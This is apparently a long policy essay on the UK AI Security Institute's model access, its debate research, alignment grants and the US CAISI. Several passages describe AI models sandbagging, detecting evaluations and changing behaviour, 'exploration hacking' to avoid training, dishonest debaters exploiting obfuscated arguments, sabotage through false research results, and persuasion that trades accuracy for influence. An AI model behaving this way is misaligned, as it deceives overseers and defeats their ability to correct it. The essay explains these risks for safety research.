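On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners only. The Financial Times reported that the institute had not received it for testing. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* noted that Anthropic had never before left the institute out of its pre-release evaluations. Unnamed British officials cited by the Financial Times feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies.

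De Zoete, the institute's director, confirmed the loss of access in a letter to Liam Byrne that month. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes him as saying that, according to Anthropic, "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". He added that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it. As of early September, the institute had lost access to only one model, from Anthropic, and was still getting OpenAI's best models.

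Anonymous sources reported a wider block. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. Politico traced the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior American official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". That claim is compatible with the institute's early test of GPT-6 Astra, since American testers could have finished first. The next day a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, in an article that Business Standard also carried. OpenAI declined to comment, and neither Anthropic nor the White House publicly confirmed the report.

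The dispute arose partly from the institute's double role. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, distinguishes between access for governments, which want to assess a model before anyone else, and access for independent evaluators, who want to check that it is safe. British ministers present the institute as an independent evaluator, but the White House, which wants to assess models first, sees it as part of a foreign government.

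On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had restored the institute's access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, repeats the newspaper's claim that Narayan had lobbied for this behind the scenes. The next day Narayan said on the record that the institute was testing "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon", which is Google's, but he did not name the others. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes him as saying that Britain had worked with the US government and the companies to "retain" access, which does not acknowledge any loss. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that ministers never confirmed a wider loss. Asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country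 relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access was restored after 17 days. That is exactly the time between Politico's report and the Telegraph's, so it probably reflects when the news was reported rather than how long the interruption lasted. The White House may have made its request well before 24 September. The institute had gone almost six weeks without Mythos 5.1 when Narayan gave his speech, and his statement doesn't make clear whether it ever received that model.

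On 1 December the institute reported that GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it had spent five months building. OpenAI was therefore still supplying recent models with their safeguards off. The institute plans to run the same test on other companies' models, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), but it has not yet shown that those companies give it the same access.

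### Does fundamental research need this access?

Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe pre-release access as the centre of the institute's operating model. A foreign government can take away the models the institute borrows, but a good deal of alignment research does not use them, so the institute may still be a suitable place for fundamental research.

Theoretical research can be done without access to a model. For example, a person might have to judge a dispute between two AI systems that are both much cleverer than they are. Whether the honest system can always win is partly a mathematical question, and a mathematician can work on it without permission from a company such as OpenAI.

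Many experiments can use open-weight models, and nobody can take back a copy that the institute has downloaded. These models are also closer to closed models than they used to be. The AI Security Institute found that two recent Chinese ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. If the newer gap holds, an open-weight model with the hacking ability of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in early September 2026, should appear between January and April 2027. That wait is manageable for a researcher on a five-year project, though too long for an evaluator who wants to warn the public.

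The estimate covers only hacking. Two models may be equally good at breaking into a network and still differ in how readily they lie, because their developers trained them differently. Open-weight developers also rarely release their full training data or a complete set of checkpoints, so researchers can study a model's internals but cannot trace how they developed during training.

To study training itself, the institute can train its own models. It would then have every checkpoint and all the data, and it could repeat the training with one thing changed, which even a generous company is unlikely to do on request. Isambard-AI has 5,448 of Nvidia's combined processor-and-graphics chips. At 40 percent of its theoretical speed, a reasonable rate for a large training run, the whole machine would perform about 5.6 × 10²⁴ operations in a month. Reaching the Hawley-Blumenthal bill's threshold of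 10²⁶ operations would take nearly a year and a half with no other users. The machine is too small to train a current frontier model in a useful time, but it could train dozens of smaller models that differ in one chosen respect.

Such substitutes can't be used to study behaviour that appears only in the most capable models. Zero Energy is a recent example. Both Astra models succeeded in every run they completed, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to the institute, quoted by Help Net Security, the successful models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built or repaired their own tools. The institute had not seen similar behaviour on its earlier test networks.

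The test was easier than the institute intended, because a badly configured router let the models reach protected systems too directly. There were also no human defenders watching. This explains little of the gap between the models, since GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantages and still failed. Researchers who had only models of Sol's ability could not have studied this behaviour. The same may be true of deception, if only a very capable model can plan a deception that survives close inspection.

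Another obstacle is that AI companies publish little about how they train models to reason and act as agents. If an OpenAI model learned to deceive because of a particular reward used in its training, a DeepSeek model trained differently might never show the problem. Researchers with the OpenAI model's weights could find the deception but would have to guess what caused it.

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, notes that recent models can detect an evaluation and change their behaviour, and he believes that even full access to weights and training logs does not solve this problem. Very few outsiders have had such access, so the claim is mostly untested. If he is right, companies could hand over everything and researchers would still lack the methods to interpret it. Developing those methods is fundamental research, and much of it can start on open-weight models.

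Limited access therefore narrows what the institute can study, but the institute remains suitable for fundamental research. It can do theory and develop methods on open-weight models and models of its own. It needs a company's help to check whether those methods also work on frontier models. White-box access to a year-old closed model would be more useful for this than two weeks with the interface of a new one. Companies might also grant that access more readily, because an older model is less useful to a competitor and the White House's reported request concerned new models.

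Theft would remain a worry. Geoffrey Irving, whom Butcher describes as a former chief scientist of the institute, told the Guardian in October that the companies' own security would not stop a hostile country from stealing their models. A second copy in a government building would give thieves another target. Researchers could avoid needing that copy by working on the company's machines, but the company could then watch what they did.

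### Three remedies

Parliament could give the state a legal right to access models. The Ada Lovelace Institute argued for statutory powers in *Safety first?*, written shortly before the Seoul AI summit of May 2024. Byrne's committee, now called the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, took up the idea on 18 November 2026 in *Guardrails for growth*, which lists the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in British safeguards. The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator separate from the government's institute, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*.

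The main difficulty, as the committee concedes, is that most of the leading developers are headquartered in the United States or China, beyond Britain's jurisdiction. Google DeepMind, based in London, is a partial exception. A British statute would not have helped in June, because Anthropic would have had to disobey either Parliament or the Commerce Department, and it would surely have obeyed its own government. Compulsion could also lose the institute some goodwill, since a company that has to cooperate may hand over only what the law requires. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the institute says it is "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers".

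The government has taken a smaller step by amending the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* dates the amendment to 19 October, with detailed rules to follow after consultation. Commentators disagree about its scope. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, believes it would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Miller, in *Cyber security*, describes a power to gather information when someone's loss of control over an AI agent has caused an incident. He adds that the minister could not immediately give MPs an example of what the clause would cover. On either reading, the power is for preventing and investigating security incidents, and would not give researchers long-term use of a model's weights.

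Smith also fears that regulation will make companies slower to offer their models in Britain. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7 percent of releases in Britain and 11 percent in the European Union, compared with the United States. The higher European figure gives her some support, but Britain had no law on frontier AI, so a duty to share models with the institute cannot have caused the British delays.

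An international agreement could deal with the conflict between two governments, which a British statute cannot. Burnham wants the G20 to adopt one, which he calls the "Manchester Compact". 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists its four principles, one of which is that independent experts can check how developers manage risks. President Trump has already dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme", and without American consent the compact would leave out most of the companies that matter. It would also come late, because the leaders do not meet until November 2027, and The Straits Times reported that Burnham accepted the world could not wait until then. Narayan seems to have restored access within weeks by negotiation, so a narrower agreement with Washington about the institute alone might be easier to get, but it would last only as long as the two governments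 stayed on good terms.

Britain could also build its own models. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes the journalist Tom Ough, who thinks Britain could narrow the gap with America and China by building on open-weight models and massively expanding its data centres. The obvious objection is the cost of catching up with companies that spend more every year. Even a good British model would not reveal what happens inside the American models that British hospitals and banks use.

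The cost matters less if the purpose is research, because modest models trained on Isambard-AI would be enough to test some ideas about where deception comes from. The institute would still need engineers who have trained large models, and its pay limits make them hard to recruit.

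## Alignment research done and funded by the UK institute

The UK AI Security Institute has done some mission-directed fundamental research like that of Bell Labs, including work that needed no access to closed models. Its best-known theoretical work is on debate, in which two AI systems argue about a question in front of a person who could not answer it alone. The theorists treated debate as a general mathematical problem, and chose it because the practical goal of making AI systems honest may depend on the answer. But they were a small part of the institute, and in 2026 several left to found a non-profit in California.

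### A small team in a testing organisation

The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* (2025) separates research on risks from research on solutions. It lists six subjects under risks, including hacking, crime and AI's influence on people, along with two groups that work on better testing methods. It lists three subjects under solutions: safeguards against misuse, control (limiting the harm a model could do even if it had bad aims) and alignment.

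Eight of the eleven headings are therefore mainly about measuring danger. The agenda contains no staff numbers. If the institute spread its 100 or so technical staff evenly across the eleven headings, alignment would have about nine people, but the true figure could easily be half or twice that. The headings exaggerate the divide between measuring danger and alignment research a little. For instance, the group that tests whether models could escape human control also looks inside models for signs that they are deliberately underperforming.

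Geoffrey Irving started at the institute as a research director in April 2024 and later became chief scientist. In *Reflections on AISI*, he recalls that he first spent about 80 percent of his advisory time on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular use. By the end he spent 20 percent on alignment and 80 percent on nearly everything else. He enjoyed the variety and thinks the advice was valuable. But an organisation with many urgent questions will tend to use a senior theorist this way, leaving only the remaining time for theory.

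The alignment team concentrated on honesty because a dishonest system could hide what its overseers most needed to know, while an honest one could help with the rest of alignment research. The team wanted what it called asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that a model has some desirable property if its training has converged, meaning roughly that more training would no longer improve its score. Theorists have to supply the proofs, and engineers then have to find out whether real training converges.

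### Two debaters and a weaker judge

Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018, when all three worked at OpenAI. They wanted a way for people to reward correct answers in training even when they could not check the answers themselves.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates debate between AI systems with an example in which one system has written a large change to a computer program. A second system says that one function gives the wrong result for a certain input, and the first defends the function line by line. The second then disputes a single line, which calls a library of ready-made code, and says the library doesn't work as claimed. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the documentation describes a different version from the one in use. A person can now settle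 the argument by looking up a version number, without reading the program.

The 2018 paper put this in terms of complexity theory, the branch of mathematics that classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. The judge in the theorem can do only an amount of work that grows as a fixed power of the question's length. One untrusted adviser helps such a judge, who can check a finished sudoku from the adviser without being able to solve it. Two opposed advisers help much more. If both play perfectly, the judge can correctly decide any problem in the class PSPACE, which contains everything a computer could solve with memory limited in the same way, however long it took.

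For example, suppose one debater claims that White can force a win from some position in a board game within fifty moves. Black has far too many possible replies for a judge to check this directly. Instead, the debaters play a single game, with the one who made the claim playing White, and the judge looks at the final position. If the claim is true, White can win whatever Black plays, and if it is false, Black can prevent White from winning within fifty moves.

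The same paper reported a small experiment with handwritten digits, in which the judge was a program that saw only six pixels of each image. It named the digit correctly 59.4 percent of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9 percent when two debaters took turns choosing them. The debaters could see the whole image, and the theorem also assumes they have unlimited computing power. Real AI systems have limited computing power, which a dishonest debater can exploit.

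### Flaws that neither side can find

The Miller-Rabin test quickly shows that a very large product of two primes is not prime, but it does not reveal the factors. Cocks's cipher is hard to break because those factors are hard to find.

A dishonest debater now says that the number is prime. She divides all the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor, which she can do without knowing where the factor is. Her opponent knows from the quick test that at least one of the ten claims is false. He has to pick a false one to win, but he can't tell which it is. If he guesses, she divides the range he picked into ten again. If only one range contains a factor each time, his chance of having picked correctly in every round is one in ten after one round and one in a million after six.

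Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Beth Barnes described it in 2020 after experiments with human debaters in which such arguments arose unplanned. Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras of Google DeepMind later worked with Irving on a version of debate that avoids the problem by not dividing questions. The debater must instead write out the entire argument in a form people could check. For the computer program, that means documentation that answers every plausible criticism in advance, which brings back most of the labour debate was supposed to save.

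### Betting on the weak spot

Prover-estimator debate, which the same three theorists published in 2025, still divides the problem into smaller questions, but the honest side no longer has to find the flaw. The prover, Alice, argues for an answer, and the estimator, Bob, only gives probabilities.

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives a probability that the true answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She also breaks the question into a few smaller claims that would together settle it.
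3. Bob gives probabilities for the smaller claims. A random draw from these produces a set of answers, and the answers imply a yes or a no to the larger question. If Bob's two sets of numbers disagree and Alice has called the direction correctly, she gains on average in proportion to the gap. Bob loses whatever she gains.
4. Alice picks one of the smaller claims, and they repeat the process with it for higher stakes.
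5. When a claim is small enough, a person judges it, and the judgement takes the place of the random draw.

In the example of the large number, Bob can now say that each of the ten ranges has a 10 percent chance of containing a factor. Alice has to pick a range where he is badly wrong, but she doesn't know which one that is. Most ranges contain no factor, so his estimate is usually out by a tenth. If she divides the range again, he will be out by about a hundredth, so she gains almost nothing from her trick.

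Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, under the protocol, an honest Alice can win against any Bob, however powerful, if her argument meets certain conditions. They also prove that for any dishonest Alice there is a Bob who beats her on average, even when neither can find the flaw in her argument. The proof constructs this Bob by having him repeatedly adjust his probabilities until Alice can no longer tell them from the truth.

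An honest Alice needs to be able to answer all the smaller claims herself, and her argument has to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong when the answer to each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong. A smaller ρ means a more robust argument. The paper's example is a drug that two-thirds of published studies support. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is 4, and a 1 percent doubt about each study causes at most a 4 percent doubt about the verdict. In a mathematical proof where each of 100 steps has to hold, ρ is 100, and a 1 percent doubt about each step could completely undermine the conclusion.

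Bob can defeat an unstable argument, even a correct one, by being slightly doubtful about everything. An honest system that has only unstable arguments will therefore lose, and its users will get no answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think the protocol should fail this way, because it cannot distinguish a correct unstable argument from a false one. They are probably right about safety, but a company wants answers, and nobody has measured how many of the questions it would ask have stable arguments.

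The proof may also require a lot of computation from Bob. The limit it sets on his computing grows with 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of smaller claims in each round. That factor is 512 for three claims and about a billion for ten. The difference in reward between an honest Alice and a dishonest one also shrinks quickly. With ρ at 4 and five rounds of division, it is 1/4,096, and making Bob accurate enough to detect it multiplies the limit by at least another 17 million. These are worst cases, and a trained model might do far better. But even though theorists count Bob's effort as comparable to Alice's, the computing could still be very expensive.

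The first published version mistakenly defined stability in a way that did not support the main theorem. Lijie Chen of Berkeley, with Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun of the University of Texas at Austin, found and fixed the error, and a July 2026 revision lists them as co-authors. GCHQ's mathematicians had no outside readers to find such errors because their papers were secret. The result is also harder to credit to government alone, since two of the three original authors worked for Google DeepMind and university researchers supplied the correct proof.

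### From the theorem to a list of questions

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes what a company would have to show, beyond a theorem about Alice and Bob, to establish that it can trust a particular model. The four researchers who wrote it all had posts at the institute.

They imagined a model somewhat better than people at AI research, working inside an AI company. It might sabotage the work, for example by reporting false results. One copy of the model discusses ideas with staff but cannot run code. Another works for perhaps 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection, does one or two weeks of human work, and sends back something like a research paper. Staff then reset the data centre. The company has trained the model through debate and continues to do so while the model works.

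To argue that this is safe, the company has to defend four claims, each of which raises questions that people could investigate.

| What the company has to show | What nobody knows yet | Who could work on it |
|---|---|---|
| Training has gone on until neither debater can do much better | Whether a model could avoid trying certain strategies so that training never reinforces them | Learning theorists and people who study models' internals |
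| A model at that point is honest in nearly all cases | Whether real research questions have stable arguments, and whether people judge the last small questions correctly | Complexity theorists and psychologists |
| The model stays honest while in use | Whether continued training keeps pace as the work changes | Engineers who train large models |
| A few dishonest answers cannot do serious harm | Whether the sealed data centre is secure, and whether many small lies could add up | Security engineers |

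The first row is the hardest. If a model has a good counter-argument but avoids using it to keep people from learning it, the argument may never come up in training, so training cannot reward its use. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking. One way they suggest to detect it is to freeze Alice and keep training Bob to beat her. If her score hardly falls, she was probably not holding back. They say they do not know how to get a firm guarantee, and expect that it will require new methods for examining a model's internals.

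Experiments only partly support debate. It has helped judges when the debaters could see something the judge could not, such as the text of a story. It has not shown the same benefit when the debaters were more capable than the judge but had little or no extra information, which is the situation that matters for a superhuman system. Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone could make a strong argument from their sketch with current techniques.

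The sketch is still useful because it identifies specific gaps in a design, as Bell Labs' systems engineers did when they found the radar gap in the Nike missile. Buhl and colleagues found more than one gap, but they described each narrowly enough that a specialist could start on it without solving alignment as a whole. The institute's agenda mentions an earlier case, the problem of finding the situations in which a model would behave badly. Interpretability researchers can work on that problem alone while theorists assume it will be solved.

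Engineers from older industries object to how AI researchers use the term "safety case". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues that alignment safety cases tend to justify a system after its developers have finished it, whereas nuclear and aviation engineers use safety cases to find and reduce hazards from the first design onwards. This criticism is fair for a document that a company writes shortly before a release, but it applies less to the debate sketch, which concerns a system that nobody has built and includes training during use. However, the sketch begins from a technique its authors already favoured. An aviation engineer would begin from the ways the system could fail, and might find different gaps.

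### Experiments on data and persuasion

The institute also studied whether removing dangerous material from training data could make open-weight models safer. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues including Irving and Xander Davies, reports a large test of this. It was a joint project with EleutherAI, a non-profit that trains open models.

Companies normally teach a finished model to refuse dangerous requests. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can undo that with a little extra training, because the model still has the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues instead trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, leaving out documents that might help someone make a biological weapon. They flagged documents using a list of suspicious terms, then used a trained classifier to choose which of those to remove. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the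 computing used for training.

The filtered models scored close to chance on questions about the dangerous material and did no worse on other subjects. When the researchers then tried to teach them the missing knowledge, the models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models with earlier protections had withstood. The paper acknowledges that a filtered model can still use dangerous information if someone puts it in the prompt or lets the model search for it.

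The project was about misuse, and an engineer could describe it as product development, but it also answered the general question of whether a model that never learned something differs in a lasting way from one trained not to say it. The researchers could answer this because they trained the models themselves and changed only the data.

The institute's persuasion research is closer to evaluation. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues from the institute and Oxford reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations.

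In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had already looked into where the ability measured in that study comes from. They had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51 percent more persuasive, and changing their instructions made them up to 27 percent more persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual mattered less. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their statements less accurate.

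This should worry anyone who hopes to use debate, because the safety case relies on people rewarding the correct side, and these experiments suggest that a system can gain influence over people while becoming less truthful. Dividing the question into smaller ones helps, since a system has less room to persuade people with eloquence about a version number than about immigration, but people make systematic mistakes on small questions too. The institute's agenda listed protocols that tolerate such mistakes as work still to do. The persuasion researchers had the subjects and methods to study this problem, and working on it with the theorists would have made good use of the two groups sharing a building.

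### The theorists leave

In June 2026 Irving and other members of the alignment team launched a non-profit with Timaeus, a small organisation that studies the mathematics of how neural networks learn. Clark (2026) reported the launch in *Import AI 461* under the founders' slogan, "Alignment is not on track". The non-profit, first called Sequent and later renamed Resolution, is based in Berkeley, though some of its researchers work from London and elsewhere. Its founding team included Jacob Pfau and Alex Holness-Tofts from the institute, and more of the alignment team joined them.

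Pfau and Irving wrote the debate safety case with Benjamin Hilton and one other person. By early 2026, Hilton was hiring for a new team at the AI Security Institute on the risks of AI agents. The institute wanted the team to focus on measures the British government could take. So within about a year of publication, at least three of the four had left the institute or taken on other work there.

Irving gave family reasons for moving back to California, called the institute his favourite job so far and agreed to stay on as an adviser, so his departure was not simply a verdict on government. He also thought that working in government had become easier, because teams that got results won more freedom. Resolution explained its wish to be independent by comparing itself with AI companies. It expected that its researchers might need to "yell" if they found only obstacles, and that inside a company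 they would drift towards urgent work. That drift is a danger in government too, as Irving's 80 percent figure shows.

Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes $108 million of firm funding from that philanthropic organisation, with another $52 million if hiring and computing needs justify it. Final confirmation came six weeks after the first conversation. The full grant is worth roughly £120 million, as much as the government's October increase for the whole institute. Resolution planned to employ 40 to 80 people within two years, at salaries well above those of most universities and non-profits. It has only one funder so far, so its funding is not secure by the standard of Bell Labs.

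The AI Security Institute was still working on alignment in 2026, when its job adverts described teams that look for misalignment in existing models. One advert, *(Alignment) Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, was for a red team, a group that deliberately tries to make systems fail. The recruit would find misaligned behaviour and trace it to deeper causes. Another, *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, which closed in June, was for a model transparency team that compares how far people can rely on the reasoning that different models write out before answering. The institute said it had "unique access" to such reasoning from several companies, whereas developers often show customers only a summary. The team also planned to reproduce, in open-weight models, an effect in which a model that learns to cheat on its tasks starts to misbehave in unrelated ways.

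Much of this counts as fundamental research because it aims to explain why training produces bad behaviour. It is also easier to combine with evaluation, since both start from an existing model. The posts are for engineers and scientists together, which is closer to Kelly's mixed teams than a group of theorists would be. Research on whether any method could keep a much more capable system honest is harder to fit in, because it does not help with current models and the people who led it have left.

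Even before they left, the institute had not fully connected theory with engineering. Its agenda listed the practical questions about debate: whether debate improves judgement, whether training reaches the point the theorem requires, whether instability is a real problem and whether obfuscated arguments appear as predicted. The safety case repeated most of them, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues were still recommending experiments in 2026. At Bell Labs, someone working nearby would have been eager for the answers, but the companies that might train models through debate were outside the institute and had no obligation to try it.

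### The Alignment Project

The institute also funds outside alignment research. It launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with more than £15 million and partners in several countries, according to the government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Researchers in any country could apply for up to £1 million. Amazon Web Services offered up to £5 million in computing credits, and private investors were ready to back start-ups.

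The AI Security Institute's *How to apply* describes the selection process. Applicants had six weeks to send a short proposal, which the institute judged on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the quality of the team. It gave each shortlisted applicant a research sponsor, an expert who spent four weeks helping them improve their full proposal. A panel that did not include the sponsors then assessed the full proposals.

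The fund received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that 101 were shortlisted and 60 won grants, about one application in thirteen. By then more partners had joined and the fund had grown to £27 million. The winners came from eight countries, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

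Their subjects range widely. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT study how rules and information shape people's behaviour, and they are applying the same mathematics to AI systems. One of their questions is what a system should remember and forget. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose outcomes follow a known probability distribution. Ordinary methods produce good models, but nobody can predict which of many possible solutions they will reach. LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is building a system with as little capacity as possible to pursue its own aims. One part of the system proposes hypotheses and another checks them.

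Most of the research the fund supports is more fundamental than the institute's own. The economists and physicists are not testing products, and some of them would probably not have worked on AI safety without the money. The fund is a good way to find such people, but it is less clear that it can keep them working on AI safety.

The government promised a second round in summer 2026, and in March the AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* still told applicants to expect one. But by mid-August the institute's *The Alignment Project* said that a similar programme was "unlikely" in 2026, though other academic grants would follow. It gave no reason. The alignment team had run the fund and supplied expert support to its grantees, so the departures in June may have contributed to the change.

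### Company money

OpenAI gave the project £5.6 million, about a fifth of the £27 million total. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon also support it, but the institute does not list how much each gave. If the total includes Amazon's £5 million in credits, OpenAI and Amazon alone provide nearly two-fifths of it. The institute tests models from some of these companies, so the arrangement deserves suspicion.

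OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* describes the gift as support for ideas that people can pursue outside the big developers. Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project* reports OpenAI's assurance that its money would affect only how many projects won, not which ones. A separate organisation, Renaissance Philanthropy, helps administer the grant. The independent panel is a further safeguard, as are the other funders, who could support a good project that one company disliked.

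One weakness of the project is that each funder may score applications by its own criteria and attach its own terms to its grants. Another is the potential for conflicts of interest on the board of seven expert advisers that, according to the AI Security Institute, guides the project's direction. Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and Sydney Levine is a researcher at Google DeepMind. Alignment is a small field, and a board without such ties would lack useful people, but the institute could publish who withdrew from which decisions.

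Company funding poses little danger to most of these grants, since OpenAI gains nothing by distorting a theorem about training methods. But a researcher who wanted to show that OpenAI's own approach to alignment cannot work might choose a less sensitive topic without anyone asking. The companies also contribute voluntarily, so they could withdraw their money after an unwelcome result. A compulsory levy would prevent that and leave them less influence over the research. The institute depends on these companies much more for access to their models than for money, so if it ever softens a finding, fear of losing that access is the more likely cause.

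### Grants or a standing laboratory

The average grant is about £450,000. If a researcher costs £150,000 a year with overheads and computing, the grant pays for three people for one year or one person for three. The institute sets the length of each project case by case. It normally pays monthly, after the work is done and only if the grantee has reported progress against agreed milestones. This protects taxpayers, but it works best for research whose steps are known in advance. Wineland's group would have missed most of the milestones it might have promised for its ion clock in 1977, but its salaries did not depend on meeting them.

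Grants have some advantages over in-house research. A fund can back sixty ideas and lose little when most of them fail, which is sensible in a field where Irving says no single approach is very likely to work. Grant-holders are also harder to divert to other tasks, because a minister cannot reassign an economist at Yale to assess a new model. And university mathematicians corrected the debate theorem, for which they needed only to read the paper.

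The argument for a standing laboratory depends on how interdependent the ideas are. Resolution is a good example. Debate is worthless if the honest outcome exists in theory but ordinary training never reaches it, so theorists of debate need theorists of learning, and both need people who can run the training. If these groups exchange ideas only every six months and superintelligence is a few years away, they will have time for very few exchanges. Sixty grant-holders in eight countries will not talk every day. Research sponsors at the institute could have connected them, but that requires an expert team at the centre.

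A permanent alignment group at the institute, with its own budget and alongside grants, would come closest to what NIST had. Total funding need not be the obstacle, since the extra money announced in October would cover a group as large as the one Irving is building, although it would leave little for anything else. But the institute has to compete for staff under civil service pay rules with Resolution, which could agree its funding in six weeks and set its own salaries.

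## The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American counterpart of the UK institute, has about an eighth of that institute's budget. It is part of NIST, which has supported slow research before. NIST physicists spent three decades improving ion clocks. CAISI itself has been less stable, and has changed its name twice since 2023. In 2026 it had three heads within four months, and, according to press reports, administration officials ordered it to stop publishing its assessments of models.

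### From safety to standards

The Commerce Department, NIST's parent, set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 on President Biden's instructions, according to Mitchell's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). No statute established it, so a later administration could change it as freely as British ministers can change their own institute. According to NIST, its early work included draft guidance for developers on assessing and reducing risks, and joint tests with the British institute.

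The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left within weeks of Donald Trump's return to office in January 2025. The new administration was dismissing probationary employees, mostly recent recruits, across the government. News reports in February said that NIST was preparing to dismiss about 500 people, which would have hit the institute especially hard because nearly everyone there was new. NIST dismissed far fewer, several dozen by early March, and it is unclear how many of them worked on AI. Still, specialists who had just taken a pay cut to join the government now had a good reason to consider other jobs.

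In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, removed "safety" from the center's name. Mitchell quotes his complaint that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The center still tested models for national security risks, and many of its public reports now concerned Chinese models. That November, for example, CAISI evaluated Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking and found it the most capable Chinese model at its release but behind the leading American ones.

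### Burns, Fall and Raman

In April 2026 the department chose Collin Burns, an alignment researcher, to run the center, but he held the job for only four days. Burns had just left Anthropic and had earlier worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team.

There are two accounts of Burns's departure. An unnamed Commerce official told Mitchell that the department had decided to "move in a different direction" while Burns was still going through the formalities of joining. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that Burns had to resign because the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. By then, the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, after the company refused it unrestricted use of its models. Only the Post's account gives a reason for the departure, and nobody has confirmed it on the record.

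His replacement, Chris Fall, had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. On 5 May, soon after he started, the center announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first. According to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026), the agreements let government testers examine models before and after release, on classified systems if necessary, and developers often supply versions with fewer safeguards or none. The center had already completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

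Later that month, the department removed the description of these agreements from its website without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The agreements themselves may well have continued.

The executive order on frontier models that Trump signed on 2 June gave the main jobs to other agencies. According to a letter from Sen. Budd's office (2026), the order requires the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency to develop a classified way to measure models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director decides when to share the results with developers and researchers.

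A week later the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government implemented this order. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the Journal said one of those officials was Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. His office also reportedly asked companies to keep new models from British testers. The center could still test models and share its findings within the government.

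The center also had little influence over what the government did with those findings. Fall's staff seem to have tested the model only days before the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that June, but Transformer concludes that the decision came from a contest among the president's advisers in which the test results mattered little. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) describes a similar contest, in which Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent were at odds.

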